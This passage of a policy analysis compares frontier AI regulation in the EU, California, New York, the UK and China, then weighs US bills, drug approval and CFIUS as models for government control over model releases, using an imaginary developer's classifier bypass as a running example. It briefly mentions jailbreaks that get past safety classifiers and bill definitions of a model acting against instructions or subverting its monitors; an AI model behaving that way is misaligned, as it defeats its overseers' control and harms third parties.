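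Outsiders cannot easily tell which companies the threshold covers, because developers rarely disclose how much computation they used. CSIS, using May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted only three models above the threshold, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. But the estimates probably miss some models, and Anthropic evidently expected the law to apply to it, since it published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025.

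New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows California's pattern, with the same thresholds for computation and revenue. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's usual one. The original bill would have barred companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this rule, which was the only standard in the bill that companies could not write for themselves. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

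Neither California nor New York approves models. California's attorney general can sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking the developer's own framework or making misleading claims about risk. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the example from the previous section, each day of delay cost Larkfield $4 million, so a $1 million fine would cost it as much as launching six hours late. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, an EU fine of 3% would be $300 million, more than the $240 million Larkfield expected to lose in a shutdown.

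In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as posing a high cyber risk. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required extra safeguards in case the model acted against its developers' intentions, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI told Fortune that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that could also work on their own for long periods. California's attorney general declined to comment.

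OpenAI broke no promise if its reading is right. Even if the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI could avoid the same problem next time by rewriting its framework, since SB 53 lets developers change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A detailed framework also carries more legal risk than a vague one. Suppose Larkfield promises that Heron's classifier will block 99% of harmful cyber requests. If it releases Heron with a classifier that blocks only 97%, it has broken the law. A rival that promised only "appropriate safeguards" could release a model that blocks 80% and have a good chance of defending itself.

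Supporters of this approach expect outside scrutiny to limit the problem. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later rules. Companies know the most about their models, so the law lets them design their own practices while officials verify their claims. But in November 2026 the report described California as still beginning to implement the law, with decisions left to make about which companies to cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

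US states have repeatedly dropped stronger requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CSIS found that the California and New York bills that became law had each included mandatory outside evaluation at some stage, but the final versions did not. Illinois kept that requirement in its frontier AI law, SB 315. These laws may also face federal lawsuits, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

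### The United Kingdom

Britain has no law that requires a frontier developer to submit a model for testing or to publish a safety framework. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's science and technology department, relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. The institute can attack a model's safeguards, tell the company what it found and publish results, but it can't delay a release.

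The institute has still influenced safeguards without legal power, for example through its work on Anthropic's classifiers. But in September 2026, when Anthropic withheld new models and the White House asked American developers to give US government testers access first, Britain had no legal right to insist on access.

British governments have considered legislation for years. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but no bill followed. In September 2026, a parliamentary committee called for one. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

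Burnham wants countries to agree to those principles in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could give the institute's work a firmer basis if countries agree to make them compulsory. This would matter little to OpenAI or Anthropic unless the United States joined, and its government has so far opposed international regulation of AI.

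### China

China's system dates from August 2023, when the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes any general chatbot.

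On paper, this is a weaker requirement than a licence. Under the older rules on algorithms that the Measures refer to, a company files within ten working days after it starts providing the service. But for generative AI, regulators developed a separate and stricter filing, which companies complete before they launch. It typically works as follows:

1. The company tests its own model and training data against a government standard.
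2. It sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and an account of how it trained the model.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and put their own questions to the model. They can send the company back to make changes.
4. If they are satisfied, they pass the case to the national CAC, which conducts its own review.
5. The service receives a filing number and appears on a public list. It must display the number to its users.

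Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, after receiving official clearance. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China had listed 302 services. A company that builds an application on a model that has already completed the process usually needs only a simpler registration.

China's standard is unusually specific. The version issued in February 2024, TC260-003, names 31 kinds of risk and requires a test bank of at least 2,000 questions. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. They also test one set of at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and another of at least 300 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and may refuse no more than 5% of the second. In November 2025, China replaced the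 document with a national standard that follows the same pattern.

These are published pass marks, which the American arrangement lacks, and they cover both missed harms and false alarms. They are much less useful for judging whether a model can help someone attack a bank. Many of the listed risks concern discrimination, privacy violations or political content, such as undermining the socialist system. A fixed set of questions also shows little about how long a determined attacker would need to find a jailbreak.

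Companies can't entirely predict the outcome from published figures either. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), the Financial Times quoted an employee of one AI company who said that its model failed the first review for unclear reasons. The company asked its competitors what officials wanted, adjusted the model and passed on the second attempt, after months of work.

If a company launches without filing, officials can order it to file, and can suspend the service if it refuses. The CAC can have services from abroad blocked if they break Chinese rules. But the Measures regulate services, and they exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public. This apparently lets a developer publish a model's weights for anyone to download without filing. The open models that most concern American officials may therefore never have gone through this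 review in the form that foreigners use.

### Legal force and detailed control

The four systems put legal force in different places.

| System | Required by law | Left to the company or to agreement | Approval before release? | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and mitigate systemic risks, report incidents, secure the model | Most of the method and the level of acceptable risk; signing the Code | No, though the Commission can act urgently | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; restriction or recall |
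| California | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents | What the framework promises | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Much the same as California | What the framework promises | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| United Kingdom | No duty specific to frontier models | Testing, access and any changes | No | No legal penalty |
| China | Security assessment and filing for public services | How the company meets the standard | Yes, in practice | Suspension or blocking of the service |

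A binding duty can thus let a developer decide almost everything about what a safeguard contains. California can fine Larkfield for breaking a promise but can't make it promise more. The EU goes further, because the Commission can reject a company's judgment that a risk is acceptable, though only after gathering enough evidence.

A document or request with little formal force can still determine in detail what companies are expected to do. The EU's Code is voluntary, yet it sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for some other harms. China's national standard is officially only recommended, but reviewers expect companies to meet the percentages it sets.

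OpenAI faced both a state law and a White House request within a few months. SB 53 legally required the company to follow its own safety framework when it released GPT-5.6, but let it decide who should get the model. The White House's request limited who could use the model at first, though it had no known legal force.

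## Should government approval of safeguards be required by law?

The case for a statute is strong, but it better supports a law on when officials may stop a model than one requiring approval before every release. Licensing would require a standard for safeguards, which developers and officials haven't agreed on. Congress could already give officials the power to stop a model for a limited time by defining serious danger, requiring written reasons and letting a court review those reasons.

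### Three designs and one bypass

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, releases Heron on 1 March. On 4 March, a security researcher at a bank finds a prompt that gets past Heron's classifier and makes the model write working exploits.

Under a licensing statute, an agency would already have examined Heron, and Larkfield would have had to prove that its safeguards met the agency's standard. If the researcher had found the bypass during that examination, the agency could have withheld permission until Larkfield repaired the classifier, and no customer would have lost a service. Because the bypass was found after the launch, the agency would have to decide whether Larkfield should keep its licence. It would review Larkfield's original test results and the researcher's prompt, and try to repeat the attack. That might take two weeks, so the agency would also need the power to suspend the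 licence in the meantime. Larkfield could appeal to a court, but Heron would probably stay offline until the case ended.

Under a time-limited stopping power, Larkfield would decide whether to launch. Once the bank reported the bypass, a named official, such as the Commerce Secretary, could order a stop only after finding that the bypass created a danger of the kind described in the statute. The official could act within hours on preliminary evidence, but would have to give written reasons and list the repairs that would end the order. Larkfield could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order. The order would lapse on a fixed date unless there was a new finding.

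With voluntary testing and liability, CAISI can repeat the attack and recommend a repair, but Larkfield decides whether to patch the classifier that night or ignore the advice. If a criminal then uses the bypass to rob the bank, the bank can sue Larkfield. A court would decide, probably years later, whether Larkfield had taken reasonable care, and the loser could appeal in the ordinary way.

Liability gives Larkfield a reason to act quickly without any official having to judge the bypass first. But the bank has to prove that Heron's help made a difference, which is hard if other models could have given the same help. Larkfield also can't pay damages that exceed its worth. And liability might discourage testing, because if CAISI had warned Larkfield of the bypass in a report, the bank could use that report as strong evidence. Larkfield's lawyers might advise against inviting CAISI to run tests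 unless the law gave some protection to companies that accept them.

### The bills in Congress

Two House bills from July 2026 contain versions of the stopping power. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July, according to Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

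Most of the FRONTIER Act concerns disclosure and auditing, and it does not require models to be licensed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes three tiers of duties. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on the model's risks and notify officials of serious safety incidents. A company that has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years must publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and undergo an annual audit. If its revenue exceeds $5 billion and its spending exceeds $10 billion, it must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Commerce Department.

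The IVO has to judge whether the company has reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough that the expected benefits outweigh it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California's law, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. If the IVO finds that such a risk is imminent, it has 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online analysis of the bill, calls it a "visibility bill at heart", but one with a "big stick attached".

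The Secretary's power to issue emergency orders puts pressure on developers to cooperate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies an order | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened, such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct by a model that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
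| How long it lasts | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | The bill sets no limit |
| First challenge | An expedited hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order | A petition within 48 hours; the Secretary has five days to answer, and silence counts as refusal |
| Court review | The federal trial court in Washington, then the appeals court | The appeals court in Washington, if the company files within 60 days |
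| Highest civil penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The Kill Switch Act would be poorly suited to a case like Fable 5, because its list of incidents doesn't include jailbreaks. An official could argue that a model helping a burglar is pursuing a goal its developer never intended, which the bill treats as a loss of control. But the bill's examples mostly concern a model acting against instructions or subverting the systems that monitor it. The bill does offer options besides a complete shutdown. Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one capability or move users to an earlier version.

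The FRONTIER Act fits better. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to find that Fable 5 created a present or impending risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. He would also have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to repair the flaw, unless the danger was too urgent. Anthropic's main defence, that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, might not have helped, because the bill disregards already available information only if people can get it from "a source other than a foundation model". This partly solves the problem of a rising baseline, since one company's weak safeguards would not excuse another's.

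However, the 45-day limit on provisional orders would not have shortened the shutdown, which lasted 18 days. The duty to specify what would end the order would have mattered more than the time limit, and so would the hearing if officials had held it within a few days.

The bill also makes its emergency power the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to send a letter like Lutnick's, which instead cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence. The Center for American Progress proposes a broader rule that would let the president restrict a model temporarily. Whichever legal authority officials used, the rule would require disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision.

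A 2025 Senate bill comes closer to a licence. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a programme of mandatory testing by the Energy Department before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. Nobody could deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without complying with the programme, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

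Senators discussed something between these designs in September 2026. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cited a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said the Commerce Secretary might get the power to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and to override state AI laws.

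### Proposals for better examiners

Other proposals focus on who examines safeguards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document from November 2026, would put teams of federal examiners inside the leading developers, with full access to facilities and models, to check safeguards while the company is still building a model. It compares this with the Pentagon's practice of stationing inspectors in weapons factories.

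The examiners would work from a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level. NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would publish it within six months. The scale is modeled on the hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Those cover dangers that change slowly, whereas officials would have to keep revising an AI scale as attackers found new techniques. The document also proposes civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. It doesn't settle whether an examiner who found a bypass in Heron could stop the release.

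In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes improving the existing executive order rather than replacing it. She objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it. She proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centres don't depend on developers for money and already have secure facilities. NIST would also publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, so a bank that wanted early access to Heron could check whether it qualified.

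### Drug approval

In May, Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared AI models with medicines, which need government approval before they can be sold. Congress introduced that requirement in two steps. In 1938, after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 people, it required companies to send safety evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. A company could go ahead if the agency didn't object within a fixed period, normally 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress required companies to wait for approval and to prove that their drugs worked.

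A company tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, sends the FDA its plans for human trials, and waits 30 days before giving the drug to people. Human trials usually have three phases, ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA then aims to decide on most applications for new kinds of drug within about a year, or eight months for priority cases. If it declines to approve a drug, it lists the deficiencies. The company can ask for a hearing and challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court.

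The rules for drugs already on sale may be more useful for AI. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, but must offer the company an expedited hearing. A company can usually strengthen a drug's warnings immediately if it notifies the FDA at the same time, but it needs approval before making major manufacturing changes. An AI licence could similarly let Larkfield tighten Heron's classifier immediately but require permission to loosen it. Without such a rule, Larkfield might have to leave a known bypass open while it waited for permission to close it.

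The comparison with drug approval is weak on testing because attackers, unlike diseases, can study test results and look for ways around them. 3,000 failed attacks on Heron are therefore much weaker evidence about a more skilled attacker than results from 3,000 patients are about the next patient. The FDA also mainly protects the people who take a drug, while the victims of a jailbreak may never have used the model. Refusing to approve a drug usually keeps it from patients, but refusing to approve Heron would not stop an attacker from using a foreign open-weight model with similar abilities, which might appear within months. A year-long review could easily last longer than the advantage it was meant to protect.

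### What bargaining does better

Informal bargaining can be quick. Commerce and Anthropic settled their dispute in 18 days, and the White House's limits on GPT-5.6 ended after 13. Engineers and officials could discuss a particular classifier without first defining what makes classifiers adequate in general. They could also trade one measure for another, for example accepting an imperfect classifier in return for better monitoring. A licensing agency that had to apply published criteria might have less freedom to do this.

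But officials can bargain under a statute too. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. Most filings are voluntary, but filing is mandatory for some deals involving sensitive technology or foreign governments. A company that doesn't file risks having the committee examine the deal later, perhaps after the buyer has paid.

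After a full filing, the committee has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, with a 15-day extension in extraordinary cases. If it finds a risk, its agencies can negotiate a security agreement with the companies. A buyer might have to keep customers' data in the United States, appoint a government-approved security officer, and pay for outside audits. If no agreement is good enough, the committee can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block it.

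The law requires the committee to consider whether an agreement will work and whether officials can verify and monitor compliance. Anthropic's vaguer promises to the Commerce Department would do badly on that test. A breach can also be expensive. In 2024 the committee disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, partly for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data after signing an agreement.

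Companies have only limited access to the courts. The law shields the president's decision to block a deal from judicial review, but in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) the federal appeals court in Washington held that due process had entitled a Chinese-owned company to see the unclassified evidence and respond before the president forced it to give up its wind farms. Anthropic, by contrast, received a letter that gave no specific details of the concern.

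If a CFIUS for AI reviewed Heron, Larkfield would file before launch, government testers would look for weaknesses, and the two sides would sign an agreement on monitoring, access and how quickly Larkfield had to fix a bypass. After the bank's report on 4 March, officials would first check whether Larkfield had met its deadline, which would probably be easier than judging whether Heron's safeguards were good enough.

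The comparison with CFIUS is weakest on timing. CFIUS reviews a purchase once, and clearance normally protects the deal from further review unless someone lied or broke the agreement. Larkfield couldn't expect the same protection for a model in which other people keep finding weaknesses. A domestic developer also has a stronger claim to release its own product than a foreign buyer has to acquire an American company, especially if courts treat a model's answers as speech. Copying CFIUS would provide deadlines and enforceable terms, but most security agreements are confidential, so outsiders still couldn't tell whether officials had treated two developers alike.

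### What a statute would fix

A law could set the same threshold for every developer. In June, officials restricted Fable 5 with a legal order and GPT-5.6 with a request, and neither company could point to a rule that explained the difference. Critics can reply that officials would still choose whom to investigate, but a law could also require the Commerce Secretary to give written reasons for stopping a model. If the Secretary stopped Larkfield's model Heron because of a bypass, Larkfield could test the same bypass on a rival's model and ask a judge why that model was still online.

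Published standards would also help developers prepare, and would answer the Foundation for American Innovation's complaint that nobody knew what approval required. In a September letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked senators to let the government, not companies, set binding standards. ARI argued separately that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. However, officials could publish a standard without a new statute, as Liu's proposal for trusted partners shows. A statute could impose a deadline, but the necessary science would still be missing.

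The strongest reason for a statute may be that it could allow judicial review, since the export control law that Lutnick used blocks most ordinary court challenges. Judges often defer to officials on national security, as the Washington court did when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. But defending an order in court would still force officials to set out their evidence, which they never fully did for Fable 5.

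Protection against favouritism is harder to guarantee. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's answers as a condition of its release. A licence could make this worse, since every launch would give them another opportunity. They might tell Larkfield that Heron's cyber tests were taking longer than expected, then mention that the president disliked its answers about immigration. The November framework is meant to prevent this by limiting examiners to national security and excluding content moderation. A deadline would help more. If Larkfield could release Heron unless the agency objected in writing within 30 days, much as drug companies could under the 1938 law, officials could no longer pressure the company by withholding a decision.

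### What a licence would cost

In the earlier example, each day of delay cost Larkfield $4 million, and an 18-day shutdown cost $240 million. A 60-day licence review would also cost $240 million, but Larkfield would pay it for every model. If officials used an emergency power to shut down one release in ten, the expected cost would be $24 million per release, the same as a six-day review.

These figures leave out the people a licence might protect. A $240 million review would be worth its cost if it had at least a 24% chance of preventing a cyberattack that did $1 billion in damage. For a pandemic that did $1 trillion in damage, about a 1 in 4,000 chance would be enough. The argument for making developers wait is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for most hacking, but the US executive order covers only cyber capabilities.

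Delay can also hurt security. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, a 60-day review that kept Heron from defenders could use up about a quarter to half of that time. An agency could reduce this loss by letting vetted defenders use Heron during the review, but it would have to choose them fairly.

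Large companies can afford a licence more easily than small ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales and 20% for one with $100 million. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by requiring an IVO only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, but a small laboratory could release an equally dangerous model without one.

AI companies are also divided on this question. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Anthropic has said it supports a statutory power to block releases, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for independent evaluators inside AI laboratories, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). OpenAI wants governments to enact safety and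 security requirements and strengthen public testing bodies.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers under government supervision. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. But KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found start-up founders and venture capitalists delighted with the White House's hands-off approach. The leading developers may sincerely want rules and also benefit from them if smaller competitors can't afford to comply.

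Those developers also want to avoid different requirements in each state. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Londoño (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework will help only if it replaces the differing state laws. ARI's coalition wants states to remain free to go further. Its position seems safer until a working federal standard is in place, because a law that overrode state rules before then could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

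A licensing agency would need more expertise than the government has shown so far. Krywko (2026) warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Private examiners could provide staff, but Larkfield would choose and pay its own IVO and might prefer a lenient one. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring IVOs to prove their independence. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer. Another solution is for the agency to charge developers fees, as the FDA has charged drug companies since 1992 to help pay for its reviewers. Fees would fund the agency without letting a developer choose its examiner.

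Rules also go out of date. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learn to train a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, the model will fall outside the law until Congress amends it. Giving officials broader discretion would avoid that gap but bring back some of the uncertainty a statute is supposed to remove. Congress could reduce the problem by having the statute set the definition of serious danger, the deadlines and the right to a hearing, and leaving test methods and thresholds to regulations that officials must review every year.
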